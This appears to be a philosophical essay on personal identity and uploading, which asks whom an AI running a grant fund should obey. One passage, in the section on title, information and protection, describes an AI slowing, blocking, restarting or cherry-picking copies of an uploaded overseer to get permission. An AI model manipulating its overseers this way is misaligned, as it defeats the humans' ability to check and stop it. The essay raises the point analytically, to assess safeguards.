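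This is a good argument against treating matching memories alone as a criterion. It has less force against modern psychological theories, which require a causal link to the earlier person. Charles has no such link to Fawkes, but an upload has one to Ada. An investigator with complete records could follow that link through the scan and every later copy, and would find the duplicates. The investigator would be tracing information rather than matter, so Williams needed a further reason to think that only matter counts.

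Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, looked to the fear of pain for a reason to favor physical continuity. A machine extracts the information from the brains of two men, A and B, and puts each man's information into the other's brain. Beforehand, the experimenter tells them that one of the resulting people will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and asks each man to choose selfishly who gets which. A wants the money to go to whoever has B's body, and B wants the reverse. Suppose the experimenter then tortures the person with B's body. The victim remembers making A's choice and protests that this is exactly what he tried to avoid, while the person with A's body remembers making B's choice and is delighted. The two men certainly seem to have swapped bodies.

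Williams then tells a second story, much like that of Parfit's prisoner. A captor tells a man that he will be tortured tomorrow, after all his memories are replaced with ones from someone else's brain. Knowing about the replacement would not make him less afraid. Yet the machine did the same thing to A, and this story only leaves out B's side of the exchange.

Williams sets out a series of cases to find where the two stories diverge. In each one, A knows in advance that torture will follow.

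1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories, and his character changes.
3. A also acquires invented memories, which fit nobody's life.
4. A's new memories and character fit those of a real person, B.
5. They fit because the machine has copied them from B, who is unharmed.
6. The machine also puts A's memories and character into B.

A plainly has reason to fear the pain that follows amnesia, and it is hard to find a later change in the series that removes that reason. Nothing changes for the person in A's body between the fifth case and the sixth. If A has moved to B's body in the sixth case, then the person left in A's body is not A, and neither is the exactly similar person in the fifth case. Since nobody else in the fifth case could be A, A would have to have ceased to exist somewhere along the series, and any particular place looks arbitrary.

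Calling some of the cases borderline would not help either, because A cannot half-expect a pain that will be definite for whoever feels it. Williams thought that settling the matter by convention would help even less. Lawyers may have to decide who owns property that has gone through bewildering changes, but no such decision could give A a reason to stop being afraid. An AI that has to decide whom to obey is closer to the lawyers' position than to A's, so Ada's instructions could stipulate an answer in a case that would baffle Ada herself.

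Williams hesitantly concluded that A should choose to have the pain go to the person with B's body, though he called even this choice risky. He also observed that the same events support psychological continuity when someone imagines them from the outside, but bodily continuity when someone imagines undergoing them. Ninan (2021) takes up this observation in *Williams on the Self and the Future*.

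The fear argument does not favour animalism over the brain theory, because A's brain never leaves his skull. The machine moves only information, so McMahan can explain A's fear as well as Olson can. Parfit's equally gradual series of physical replacements is another reason for caution. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* (2013) credits McMahan with reviving the belief that physical continuity is part of what matters to people about their own futures, and returns to Williams's cases to argue against it. Williams's series shows how hard it is to believe that a change of memories could spare someone pain, but it does not establish whether this intuition is reliable.

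### The thinking animal

Animalists have an argument that does not depend on imaginary machines. Psychological theorists usually say what it takes for Ada to persist without saying what sort of thing she is, and Olson challenges them for this omission. The argument applies to Ada at her desk as follows.

1. There is a human animal in Ada's chair.
2. That animal is thinking about grants.
3. Ada is the only thing in the chair that is thinking about grants.
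4. So Ada is that animal.
5. No human animal persists by virtue of psychological continuity.
6. So Ada does not persist by virtue of psychological continuity.

The claim about how animals persist is separate from the claim that we are animals. Olson observes that one could replace "animal" with "parent" or "philosopher" and validly conclude that Ada is a parent or a philosopher, but this would not show how long she will exist. Animalists support the claim about persistence by pointing to the fetus, which is the same animal as the later adult though it has no psychology to continue, and to the transplant, which seems to move an organ from one animal to another.

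Anyone who denies that Ada is the animal has to say whether the animal thinks. It has a healthy brain and behaves exactly as she does. If it thinks, there are two thinkers in the chair, and by Locke's definition the animal is also a person. Ada could not tell which of the two she was, because the animal would share any reason she had for believing she was not the animal. McMahan's theory faces the same difficulty, because a brain is not an animal either.

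Shoemaker replies that human animals do not think at all, because mental states by their nature belong to things that persist by psychological continuity, and organisms do not persist that way. This leaves a single thinker but has serious drawbacks. If the reason applies to organisms in general, dogs don't think either, and a human organism is physically just like a conscious being but has no consciousness. Olson calls the result a dualism of mind and life. Shoemaker at least offers an explanation, but it is hard to accept unless one is already convinced that Ada is not an animal.

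The philosopher Harold Noonan accepts that the animal thinks but denies that it is a person, because he reserves that word for things that persist psychologically. He adds that "I" refers only to persons. When the animal says "I run this fund", it is talking about Ada, not itself, so neither is mistaken about what it is. This deals with the problem of self-knowledge, but there are still two thinkers. *Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons* argues that this is not a problem, because material objects commonly share their matter, as a statue does with its bronze. Someone who already accepts Lewis's view that two people can share a past before fission has little reason to be shocked that a person and an animal share their matter now. For everyone else, Noonan's reply doesn't address the strangest part of the objection, which is that two things are thinking Ada's thoughts.

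*New animalism* accepts that Ada is an animal but denies that animals persist without psychology. On this view, the surgeons cut an animal down to a cerebrum, move it and give it a new set of parts. Olson finds this unprincipled. An animal doesn't go with its transplanted liver, even though it needs a liver to stay alive and can live for years without a working cerebrum. And if an animal can survive in a vegetative state through bodily continuity alone, the body that the surgeons leave behind without a cerebrum should also be Ada, which would make her two things.

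A new animalist could say that psychological continuity takes priority whenever both kinds are present. Then surgeons could kill Ada by removing her cerebrum and destroying it on a tray, but not by destroying it inside her head. The transplant story would also contain four human animals, where everyone else counts two. Olson allows that someone might still develop a theory of organisms that makes sense of these results. Until someone does, new animalism is an attractive combination of views that remains largely unexplained.

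### The objection from transplants

Most people who hear the transplant story think Ada goes with her cerebrum. Parfit wrote that getting a new skull and a new body is "just the limiting case" of getting a new heart and new lungs. Animalists generally admit that this intuition counts against them but argue that other considerations outweigh it.

Olson has also tried to explain the judgment away. In real life, whoever has Ada's memories and character is always the same animal as Ada, so people may be relying on a good sign of identity in an imaginary case where it misleads them. *Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons* replies convincingly that fingerprints are also a good sign of identity in real life, yet nobody feels that Ada would go wherever her fingerprints went. A sign's reliability in real life therefore doesn't by itself explain why people side so firmly with the brain when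 the usual signs conflict.

Snowdon weakens the judgment more effectively. Suppose Ada has a tumour that will kill her unless surgeons replace her whole brain with a healthy one from a donor. The operation will wipe out her memories, plans and preferences. Despite these terrible losses, it is not obvious that Ada would cease to exist, and perhaps it is still not obvious if the new brain brings the donor's memories with it. But if the patient might be Ada, then it is not obvious that the patient is the donor, and a brain transplant might be like a liver transplant, in which the recipient remains the same person with a new organ. Snowdon claims only that people should be less sure that Ada would not survive, not that she would.

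Mark Johnston raises another problem for animalists. Before the surgeons put Ada's cerebrum into Beth's head, they might keep it alive in a vat, where with the right stimulation it would presumably be conscious. The vat would then contain a conscious being that is not an animal. Animalists must say either that the surgeons created this being by cutting away everything around it, or that the cerebrum was already conscious inside Ada's skull. If it was, there were two thinkers in Ada's chair, which is the result animalists hold against their opponents. When the surgeons install the cerebrum in Beth, they either end this conscious being's existence or leave two thinkers inside her. Van Inwagen can avoid the difficulty for a whole brain by counting it as an organism, but not for a cerebrum. Johnston's case is a stronger objection to animalism than the judgment about transplants alone, because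 it uses the animalists' own method of counting thinkers.

### Uploads as new persons

The organism, body and brain theories all imply that a person does not survive an upload made in a single scan, although they disagree about transplants. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, traces this agreement to a general fact about matter. A material thing can replace all its parts over time but not all at once, and nobody can send a stone or a dog by telegraph. Whether the scanner destroys Ada's brain or leaves it intact, it does not turn the brain into information and move it. The laboratory's computer was never an embryo of a few dozen cells or a three-pound lump of soft tissue.

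None of this stops the upload from being a person. Animalism says that *human* people are animals, and it is consistent with there being gods or intelligent robots who are people without being organisms. An upload with reason and self-consciousness would qualify under Locke's definition, and if rights depend on having a mind of that kind, it would have rights. It would still be a new person, who began to exist when the laboratory started the program and who has mistaken but entirely sincere memories of founding a fund. Ada's AI would have to take its interests seriously, as it does those of the fund's applicants, but could not treat its messages as coming from Ada. (In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, Olson (2022) asks separately whether an upload might be just as good for someone as surviving.)

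To illustrate the difference between an original and a copy, Olson imagines two societies with the same scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants only a replica to answer its many questions about his work, so as to spare the man himself. The Austrian society wants to bring the real Wittgenstein back to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan, so the procedure cannot give the British a mere replica and also give the Austrians the real man.

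The inventor Ray Kurzweil has suggested that a person is a pattern, which would avoid the demand for continuous matter. Walker's comparison of a person to a play is similar. Olson objects that patterns don't change or do anything. Ada falls asleep every night, which the text of *Hamlet* cannot do. A particular performance can change from one minute to the next, but the performances before and after uploading would be two different things, so this version doesn't explain how Ada could survive the upload.

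The theory of temporal parts offers another way to explain how something could get from the brain to the computer. If any collection of temporal parts makes up an object, then some object consists of Ada until midnight and the laboratory's computer afterwards. But this object exists whether or not anyone scans Ada, and so does one that consists of Ada until midnight and her neighbour afterwards. The theory therefore guarantees that something gets from the brain to the computer, but not that it is Ada. To show that it is, a theorist would have to argue separately that the scan makes the right kind of connection, which psychological theorists were already trying to show.

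A physical theory is more compatible with a nonbiological continuer if the change is gradual. Surgeons already fit pacemakers, and nobody thinks the patient becomes a new person. Researchers have also worked on a microchip to replace a damaged hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Sauchelli cites work in the philosophy of biology on which an organism persists as long as enough of its internal organisation does, even without an unchanging core. If artificial parts could maintain that organisation, a person might not need to be made of carbon to persist, although an organism theorist would still need to find something in the finished machine that counted as being alive.

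McMahan's theory has no such requirement for the rest of the body, so the principal's survival would depend on whether a brain that had gradually become silicon was still the same brain. Hauskeller warns against assuming that it must be the same because each step is small. Water cooled one degree at a time stays liquid for many steps and then freezes. A gradual process can therefore produce a sudden change, but this gives no reason to place the change at any particular proportion of silicon.

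## Narrative and agency-based accounts

Psychological and physical theories both describe persistence as something that happens to Ada. Her memories overlap from day to day, or her cells stay alive, however she understands or directs her life. Some philosophers think a person partly brings about her own persistence by understanding her life as a story or by acting on long-term plans. This idea matters for an AI that takes instructions from Ada, because most of her instructions are part of some plan.

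### Schechtman's self-narrative

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman compares two people who ask "Who am I?" An amnesiac wants to know which past is hers. A confused adolescent knows her past but wonders which of her beliefs and values are really her own. Schechtman thinks philosophers have concentrated on the amnesiac's question, which she calls the reidentification question, and neglected the adolescent's, which she calls the characterization question.

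People usually care about identity because of survival, moral responsibility, concern for their own future, and compensation. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Constitution of Selves*, Schechtman argues that all four depend on characterization. Suppose Ada approved a foolish grant while delirious with fever. Nobody doubts that she signed it, but people may still ask whether the decision was hers in the sense that would justify blaming her.

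On Schechtman's view, an action or experience is Ada's own if it has a place in the story by which she understands her life. She need not tell this story to anyone, or even to herself. In *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview with the Finnish philosophy journal niin & näin, Schechtman says that when she sits down to write, she does so as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career, and this background shapes the experience. Ada might similarly read an application as someone who once rejected a good one and regretted it. Psychological continuity leaves this structure out, so a theorist who simply counts connections gives Ada's decision to start the fund no more weight than her belief about when the bus leaves.

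Schechtman places two constraints on the story. The *articulation constraint* requires that Ada be able to explain parts of it when asked, such as why she made a decision or holds a belief. If she kept rejecting applicants from one university and could not say why, the hostility behind her decisions would be less fully hers than a principle she could defend. The *reality constraint* requires the story to fit basic facts about the world and what people are like. Ada may misremember a date, or disagree with her sister about whether their childhood was happy, but she can't become a former astronaut by believing she is one.

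### People who do not live by a story

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson denies both that everyone experiences life as a narrative and that everyone should. He describes himself as *Episodic*. He remembers falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up towards him, and knows that it happened to the same human being, but has no sense that it happened to the self he is now. Henry James similarly wrote that one of his early books seemed to be the work of "quite another person than myself".

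One reply to Strawson is that Schechtman's narrative is mostly implicit, so he may have one without noticing. Olson and Witt (2019), in *Narrative and persistence*, suspect that Strawson has a more demanding notion of narrative than the philosophers he criticises. Strawson anticipates this, and says that if making coffee counts as a narrative because it involves doing things in the right order, then the claim that everyone lives narratively is trivial. Schechtman requires more than that, since her narrators keep track of a whole life in which some events matter more than others. But a more demanding requirement makes it more likely that some healthy people don't meet it.

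Mackenzie (2010) answers Strawson with a memoir of psychosis, whose writer recalls that "No core holds things together". The memoir shows how badly a life can go without any integration, but its writer had lost the connection between one moment and the next, while Strawson lacks only a sense of having been present in his distant past. The case also counts against Schechtman, whose constraints Mackenzie finds too restrictive. Lukić (2024) concludes that Strawson's thesis limits the narrative view without offering a valid alternative, which seems about right.

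A rule that gave authority only to people with a strong sense of their own story would exclude some people who plainly ought to have authority. If Ada were Episodic, for example, the rule could deny her authority over her own fund. She might feel that some earlier self had set it up, but still know that she had signed the papers and accept responsibility for them. Strawson says that his own Episodic outlook does not make him irresponsible, and he allows that his past has special moral relevance to him now.

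Good storytellers are not always reliable either. John Dean, a witness at the Watergate hearings, described his conversations with President Nixon in detail. Missing tapes that turned up later showed that he was right about each person's basic position but wrong about what people said in particular conversations. Strawson suggests that some people just fill gaps in their memory with whatever makes a coherent story, and he sees no reason to think that pride or guilt explains Dean's mistakes.

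### Whose story the upload tells

Suppose Ada's upload writes to the AI, "I founded this fund." It can explain why it did so, what it hoped for and which early grants it now regrets. It passes the articulation constraint as easily as Ada does, but it is harder to tell whether it passes the reality constraint.

Olson and Witt argue that a sincere and coherent story is not enough to make someone the same person as its hero. Their example is a woman with the delusion that she is Shakespeare reincarnated. She took the details from history books but has forgotten doing so. Although she can explain coherently how writing the plays made her who she is today, she is not Shakespeare.

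Requiring the story to be true seems natural, but an investigator can't check it without already knowing which past person the story is about. If a man's story includes winning the sack race at a school sports day in 1963, for example, the investigator has to find out whether he was the boy who won. Saying that reincarnation is contrary to the nature of persons does not help, because whether people can be reincarnated depends on what it takes for them to persist.

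The AI can confirm that a woman named Ada founded the fund on a certain date, and that every other detail in the upload's account is correct. It still has to establish whether the upload is the founder, because "I founded this fund" is true only if they are the same person. The reality constraint requires the AI to reject a false story, but the AI can't use it to determine whether this one is false.

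Another criterion has to settle which past events belong to a person, and the verdict on the upload depends on which criterion the AI uses. Bělohrad (2014), in *On Schechtman's Person Life View*, notes that in Schechtman's earlier theory, the events that literally belong to a person are roughly those in the history of her body. By that standard the upload's story is false, because no computer in the laboratory was present when Ada signed the papers. Olson and Witt consider a different standard, on which an event can figure in someone's story only if she remembers it. This excludes the would-be Shakespeare, because none of his experiences caused his beliefs in the way experiences cause memories. It doesn't exclude the upload if quasi-memory is enough, but if genuine memory is required, the standard is again open to Butler's charge of circularity.

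A defender of Schechtman can reply that she was mainly answering the characterization question and never needed a story to make anyone persist. This is the best reply, but she did not always keep to it. Olson and Witt quote her claim that an identity-constituting narrative "creates a single, temporally extended subject of experience". They argue that the idea fails even without delusions. Suppose Sigmund, born in 1856, forms his first story about himself in 1860, and it goes back one year. If his existence reaches exactly as far back as his story, he began in 1859. As an adult he extends the story back another year, so now he began in 1858. A theorist could remove the contradiction by dating his beginning from the story that reaches furthest back, but then Sigmund, by extending his story as an adult, makes it true that he existed as a small child in 1858.

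The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) raises the objection that a person can gather her experiences into a story only if she lasts long enough to have them and do the gathering. The philosopher David DeGrazia accepts a narrative account of characterization but agrees that it depends on numerical identity. Ada's AI could still use her story to judge whether a surprising message reflects her settled values or a passing mood, but it would first need to know that the message was hers.

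### The person-life view

Schechtman changed her position in *Staying Alive* (2014). In her interview with *niin & näin*, she distinguishes the *moral self*, who can reason and take responsibility, from the *basic person*, who exists before she acquires those abilities and can survive losing them. Only the moral self needs narrative skills, and a person can have more or less of a moral self. A baby and a patient with advanced dementia are basic persons. Animalists use the same examples to argue that people are organisms. Schechtman accepts that the baby and the later adult are the same being, but thinks this being is social and psychological as well as biological.

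On this *person-life view*, a person continues as long as her person life does. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Staying Alive* describes three strands in such a life: someone's bodily and mental capacities, her everyday activities and dealings with others, and the institutions that make those dealings possible. The strands normally support one another. For instance, parents talk to a baby as someone who will one day answer, and this helps the baby learn to talk. No single strand is necessary or sufficient, and Schechtman says that "the tangle itself" is what matters. She thinks it would be absurd for a doctor to tell a husband that his animal wife had survived a stroke but his rational wife probably had not, since he has one wife and all his concerns are about her.

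Other people can hold someone's place when she cannot hold it herself. A patient in a vegetative state still has a name and perhaps health insurance, and her family may visit and play her favourite music. Schechtman calls the social setting that provides such places *person-space*.

On Schechtman's theory, a person whose old body dies in a brain transplant clearly survives as the patient with the new body, because friends and institutions would naturally transfer their dealings to that patient. If the old body survives, or if fission produces two continuers, Schechtman thinks what happens to the person depends partly on how relationships and institutions would develop. After fission, everyone's concerns may no longer focus on a single individual.

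This partly avoids the circularity. "I founded this fund" is now true if the life in which Ada founded it continues as the upload's life, and the theory specifies what such a life consists of. But the upload has only some of those components. Its memories and character continue Ada's, but it has no organism, and nobody has yet decided how to treat it. Because no single component is decisive, the theory cannot settle whether the upload is Ada until people have responded to it.

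Schechtman denies that people can make a story about themselves or others true by telling it. Her view therefore avoids the worst case, in which an impostor becomes Ada because everyone believes him. But something other than public acceptance must then distinguish an impostor from a genuine continuer. For an upload, the candidates are again the body and the causal history of the memories, and her view gives no rule for choosing between them.

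Bělohrad objects to the role that the person-life view gives to other people's attitudes. Before an operation that might move her to a new body, a patient asks whether she should fear the pain afterwards. The view implies that the answer may depend on whether others will come to see the patient in the new body as her, but it is hard to believe their opinion could make her fear reasonable. The objection is at least as serious for an AI, because the AI would be one of those others. If the AI obeyed the upload, the upload would have Ada's money and her work, and her colleagues would find it easier to treat the upload as Ada. Whether the upload had taken over Ada's life would therefore depend partly on what the AI chose to do.

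Bělohrad also observes that a place in person-space can outlast the person. Families talk to the dead at their graves and tell a son that his mother would not have wanted him to leave university. After Ada's death, the fund could keep paying grants in her name for years. Her place would still influence what people did, but she could not give new instructions.

### Korsgaard on agency and plans

Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), replies to Parfit by starting from action. She asks what makes someone with many conflicting desires one person, even at a single moment. In one reported case, a split-brain patient shoved at his wife with one hand and tried to hug her with the other. The two halves of a brain have to reach one decision because they share one body, and if they send it contradictory orders, neither gets anything done.

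Deliberation adds another kind of unity. Someone deciding what to do thinks of herself as choosing among her desires for reasons, rather than waiting to see which is strongest, and so she identifies with some principle or way of choosing.

Both kinds of unity extend through time because most of what people care about, such as friendships and careers, takes time. Korsgaard therefore reverses the usual order of explanation: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Following Kant, she distinguishes the standpoint from which people explain and predict behaviour from the standpoint from which they decide how to act. She holds that an agent has to regard herself as unified when deciding, but does not claim that this unity is a further metaphysical fact.

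Korsgaard's account bears directly on who has authority over an AI. Suppose Ada tells her AI to pay a laboratory in three yearly instalments, but to ask her before the last one. She is making a plan, not just expressing a current preference. The plan leaves a decision for later, which she expects to make herself, and the AI is one of her means of carrying it out. On this account, the natural person to consult in the third year is the agent whose plan it still is, and a being that merely resembled Ada would have no claim to be consulted.

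Korsgaard compares a person to a state. A nation is a group with a shared history and traditions, but it becomes a state only when its citizens adopt a way of making decisions and give certain decisions "an authoritative status". Similarly, Ada has many passing wishes, but her AI should act on what she decides. The comparison also allows for agents larger than one human being, such as a corporation.

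Korsgaard's argument supports a physical criterion for now, because the basic unit of action is a human body, but new technology could change that. She considers Thomas Nagel's *series-person*, who lives in a society that replicates everyone over thirty in new matter once a year. A series-person could carry out plans and keep up friendships, so Korsgaard counts the whole series as one person. She does not extend this to copies that exist at the same time, because they would not necessarily lead a common life.

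Korsgaard also cares who starts a change. If a coward chooses surgery to become brave, he may preserve the kind of continuity that matters to him, however different he becomes. He does not preserve it if someone else imposes the change. Korsgaard is discussing changes of character, but the same reasoning might distinguish an upload that Ada arranged so she could keep running the fund from one that a thief made while she slept. The two files could be identical, and neither a memory test nor a theory about brains would take account of who arranged the upload, but that seems relevant to whether the upload is carrying out Ada's plan.

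Carrying on Ada's plans is clearly not enough to make someone Ada, since a new director could take over the fund and follow her intentions faithfully for twenty years. Korsgaard can answer that the director has a life of his own, in which the fund is one project, whereas the upload would take up all of Ada's plans at once, including dinner with her sister on Friday. This answer works well if Ada's body is gone. If she is still alive, she and the upload both intend to go to the dinner, and each has to deliberate as the person who arranged it. Korsgaard's argument explains why each must think of herself in that way, but it gives an AI that receives messages from both no reason to prefer one to the other.

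## Whether authority has to follow personal identity

Theories of identity try to determine which later being is Ada, but her AI might be able to decide whom to obey without settling that question. Authority often passes from one person to another, as when a fund gets a new director and the staff follow his instructions without thinking he is the old one. Much of the philosophical support for separating authority from identity comes from Derek Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters in survival.

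### What matters in survival

Under the non-branching condition, Ada ceases to exist when surgeons divide her brain between Lefty and Righty. But if one successful transplant is as good for her as ordinary survival, a second success can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what people have reason to care about is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called *Relation R*, whether it connects them to one later person or several.

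Parfit thought two views about what follows were defensible. The *Extreme Claim* is that nothing justifies special concern for one's own future unless identity is some deep further fact. The *Moderate Claim* is that Relation R justifies it. Connectedness comes in degrees, so on the Moderate Claim Ada may reasonably care less about herself at ninety than about herself tomorrow. Authority is harder to reduce by degrees. Bernard Williams raised this problem about promises, which do not come in degrees, and it applies equally to commands. An order to stop a payment either binds the AI or does not, however much of Ada's earlier character the sender has kept.

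The fission argument assumes that both survivors have what matters. Anthony Brueckner objected that Parfit needed to show that Relation R is what matters (reported in Parfit 1993). Muñoz-Corcuera (2024), in *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario?*, doubts that both survivors would have what matters. He wants to go on holiday with his wife, spend time with his children and keep his university post, and it is far from clear that two successors could both do these things. Sending one successor to Australia would not help, because that one would lose all three.

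This is not a very strong objection about survival, because people lose jobs and marriages without ceasing to exist. It is a better reason not to extend Parfit's conclusion to authority. Lefty and Righty can both love Ada's sister, but if each may spend the fund's whole balance, they can promise the same money twice.

Ernest Sosa accepts for the sake of argument that identity is non-branching psychological continuity, but thinks identity could still matter. Someone might love cubes without ever having cared about square faces or six-sidedness. When she learns that cubes are six-sided solids with square faces, she should start valuing such solids rather than stop loving cubes. Similarly, Sosa thinks that people who value identity should value non-branching continuity, even in a case of fission.

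Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, replies with the example of a different stone. Someone who values amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness may reasonably value it less when she learns that it is ordinary quartz that happens to be violet. Which comparison fits depends on why people valued identity. If they thought it was something deeper than memories and plans, learning that it isn't seems more like the amethyst case. Mark Johnston takes a middle position. He argues that it is reasonable to extend self-concern to both survivors in a bizarre case like fission, but that this doesn't show that identity is unimportant in ordinary life. Weir points out that this is little help with uploading, which is one of the bizarre cases.

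Lewis's multiple-occupancy view seems to let identity and continuity matter together, since two people exist before the split and both survive it, but Parfit found a case that separates them. If a laboratory makes two uploads of Ada and then deletes the second, the person who continued as the second no longer exists, though someone psychologically continuous with her is still running. Lewis conceded that, before the split, she could rationally want only that someone continuous with her would survive, not that she herself would.

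In *Endurance, Psychological Continuity, and the Importance of Personal Identity*, Trenton Merricks (1999) rejects the assumption that identity consists in continuity. He holds that people *endure*, meaning that a person is wholly present whenever she exists and has no temporal parts. Ada's persistence from Monday to Friday is then just the fact that the same Ada is there on both days. Psychological continuity is a different relation, so even if non-branching continuity and identity always occurred together, they would be two facts. An argument that non-branching has no value of its own would therefore not count against the value of identity.

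Merricks also asks readers to imagine that God will destroy him, create an exact duplicate and give it endless delights. He would want to know beforehand whether the duplicate would be him, and it is hard to believe that the answer should not matter to him. His reply blocks Parfit's argument if people endure, but he does not claim to have proved that they do. In *Self and Identity*, he goes on to argue that identity with a future person explains why it is appropriate to look forward to her experiences, and that none of psychological continuity, narrative connectedness or unity of agency can account for all the ways a transformation can be good or bad for someone.

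### Separate concerns and separate relations

Even if Parfit is right about what Ada has reason to want for herself, it does not follow that her AI should obey whoever stands in Relation R to her. She might care about her daughter's future as much as her own without letting her daughter spend the fund's money. David Shoemaker (not Sydney Shoemaker, who introduced quasi-memory) makes a more general point in *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns* (2007). He argues that moral responsibility, compensation and self-concern may each be related to identity in a very different way, though many philosophers have looked for one relation behind all three.

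In a 2016 essay he proposed that these concerns depend on several kinds of *ownership*. Something like robust psychological continuity makes a future experience someone's own for the purpose of self-concern. Ownership of an action depends instead on whether the psychological elements that contributed to the agent's will are still there. Someone can also be a joint owner of what a group did.

After a nondestructive scan, these concerns might apply to different people. Suppose Ada defrauded a donor the week before the scan, and the scanner burns her scalp. The upload still has the greed and the dishonest plan behind the fraud, so perhaps it deserves blame along with her. But only the woman with the burn seems to be owed compensation for it. If blame and compensation can go to different people, authority to instruct an AI need not follow either, though David Shoemaker's argument is not about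 that kind of authority.

*The practical importance of personal identity* defends another candidate, direct control. Ada has a special responsibility for what her hand signs because she can move the hand simply by deciding to. Thought experiments about amnesia and replication seem to show that this control only happens to accompany identity. But direct control would not help choose between Ada and her upload, since both have to send the AI a message.

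Eric Olson's animalism also leaves these questions open, because he thinks it is up to ethicists to say when self-concern is rational and who is accountable for what. He suspects that these practical relations follow psychological continuity rather than the life of the organism. An animalist could therefore consistently hold that the upload is not Ada but that the AI should obey it.

Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, replies that nobody can detach identity from ethics this completely. People need the word "I" to decide what to do. When Ada thinks "I will review this grant in March", the word refers to the woman who is deciding, who will do the review and who will live with the result. Theories of identity are about the persistence of that individual. So identity over time matters in practice, at least while someone is making and carrying out plans,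 and any theory of it has ethical implications.

Gurba is probably right that identity cannot be irrelevant to someone who is deliberating, but his argument doesn't establish that other people's dealings with her must always follow it. For Ada's AI, much depends on how she worded her instructions. If she wrote "Ask me before the last instalment", the AI has to work out which later individual "me" refers to. It could follow "Ask whoever is running the fund by then" without a theory of identity, because that instruction refers to a role.

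### Title, information and protection

An AI might defer to Ada for three reasons. The first is *title*, because the fund is hers and she gave the AI its job. The second is *information*, because she knows better than anyone what she wants. The third is *protection*, because someone outside the AI must be able to stop it if it goes wrong. In ordinary life all three are reasons to defer to Ada, so nobody has to ask which matters most.

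We can test whether a reason for obeying Ada depends on who she is by imagining a stranger who happens to share her values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some of the relations in psychological connectedness, such as having the same beliefs and goals or a similar character, can hold between different people. If the reason is just as good for obeying the stranger, it does not depend on who Ada is.

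| Candidate | Title | Information | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload that Ada did not appoint | only if it is Ada | excellent at first, then less current | only if the AI does not control its hardware |
| Upload that Ada appointed before a nondestructive scan | yes, even if it is a new person | excellent at first, then less current | only if the AI does not control its hardware |
| Stranger with similar values | no | good on general aims, poor on details | yes, with access and a way to stop the AI |
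| Human director whom Ada appointed | yes | as good as her briefing | yes, with access and a way to stop the AI |

Title depends on history. Ada set up the fund and signed the AI's instructions, and she keeps her title without doing anything more. A stranger who would have set up an identical fund has no claim on this one. If the upload is not Ada, its memory of signing gives it no claim either, because it is quasi-remembering someone else's signature. Identity therefore matters when Ada has made no other arrangement. But she can give her authority to someone else. If she writes before a nondestructive scan that the AI should take instructions from the upload, the upload's standing comes from her appointment. Olson and Parfit could then disagree about what the upload is and still agree that the AI should follow its instructions.

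Information here means knowing what Ada wants. On the evening of the scan, the upload knows this about as well as she does, including a doubt about one applicant that she has never mentioned. After that, its knowledge of her wishes gradually goes out of date, though it still knows its own. The stranger would probably approve most of the same grants, but would not know that Ada had half-promised a laboratory a second year of funding. Information is therefore a matter of degree, and someone can have a good deal of it without being Ada.

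It is also a weak basis for authority. The AI could consult the upload as it might consult Ada's diary, without taking orders from it. And if information were the only reason to defer to Ada, an AI that became good enough at predicting her decisions could stop asking her. (The same worry arises for *assistance games*, alignment proposals in which an AI learns what a person wants from her behaviour.)

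Protection requires someone outside the AI's control who can see what the AI is doing, judge it and stop it. An outside auditor could do this without sharing Ada's taste in research. An accurate upload of Ada would have the necessary judgment, but it might not be independent. If the upload runs on servers that the AI pays for, the AI could slow it down, block its messages, or restart it from an earlier copy after an argument. The AI could also run several copies and ask the most agreeable one for permission. On such servers, even an upload that was certainly Ada would be a poor safeguard.

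The three reasons also support different powers. Title supports the power to spend the fund's money, information supports a right to be consulted, and protection supports only a power to stop the AI. Ada's AI therefore need not look for a single being to inherit all her powers. An auditor, for example, could have the power to freeze payments but not to make them. The drawback is that anyone able to stop the AI could also obstruct Ada, but no one would have to decide whether the auditor or the upload was her.

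### Agency law on the death of a principal

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, has rules for what happens when the person they act for dies. It offers only a comparison, because a machine or computer program cannot be a legal agent, according to a US law textbook by Kleinberger (2011). The vocabulary also differs, since *actual authority* in agency law belongs to the agent, not the principal, and is roughly permission to act for the principal.

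The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) sets out general rules of US agency law. Courts often follow the Restatement but do not have to. An agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and both must agree to this. Under section 3.07(2), an individual principal's death ends the agent's actual authority, but the termination is "effective only when the agent has notice" of the death.

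The earlier rule was stricter. Under the previous Restatement, quoted in *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, the principal's death ended the agent's authority without notice, with some exceptions. Gross's *The Law Of Real Estate Brokers* quotes a court's reason for ending it at once: "There can be no agent where there is no principal."

That reasoning makes the agent's authority depend on the principal's existence, a requirement the newer rule relaxes. If an owner dies on Monday and her agent sells her house on Tuesday without having heard, the agent still has authority from someone who is dead. For durable powers of attorney, the Arizona Legislature's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice* similarly provides that what an agent does in good faith, without actual knowledge of the death, generally binds the principal's successors. Lawmakers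 could relax the requirement without changing their idea of what a person is.

If a court treated the destruction of Ada's brain as her death, by analogy the AI's permission to act would end once it learned what had happened, however accurate the upload was. Her written appointment of the upload might not help. The American Law Institute requires agents to obey lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal", but her death would have ended the agency that this duty belongs to. The upload would have to appoint the AI again, and would need its own title to the fund to do so.

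Another of the Institute's rules could apply without anyone deciding whether Ada had died. Under section 3.09, an agent's authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer want it to act. After learning of a scan, Ada's AI might reasonably conclude that she would not want a large payment to go out while people disagreed about who was in charge, and hold it back.

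### Dearnaley's one-vote rule

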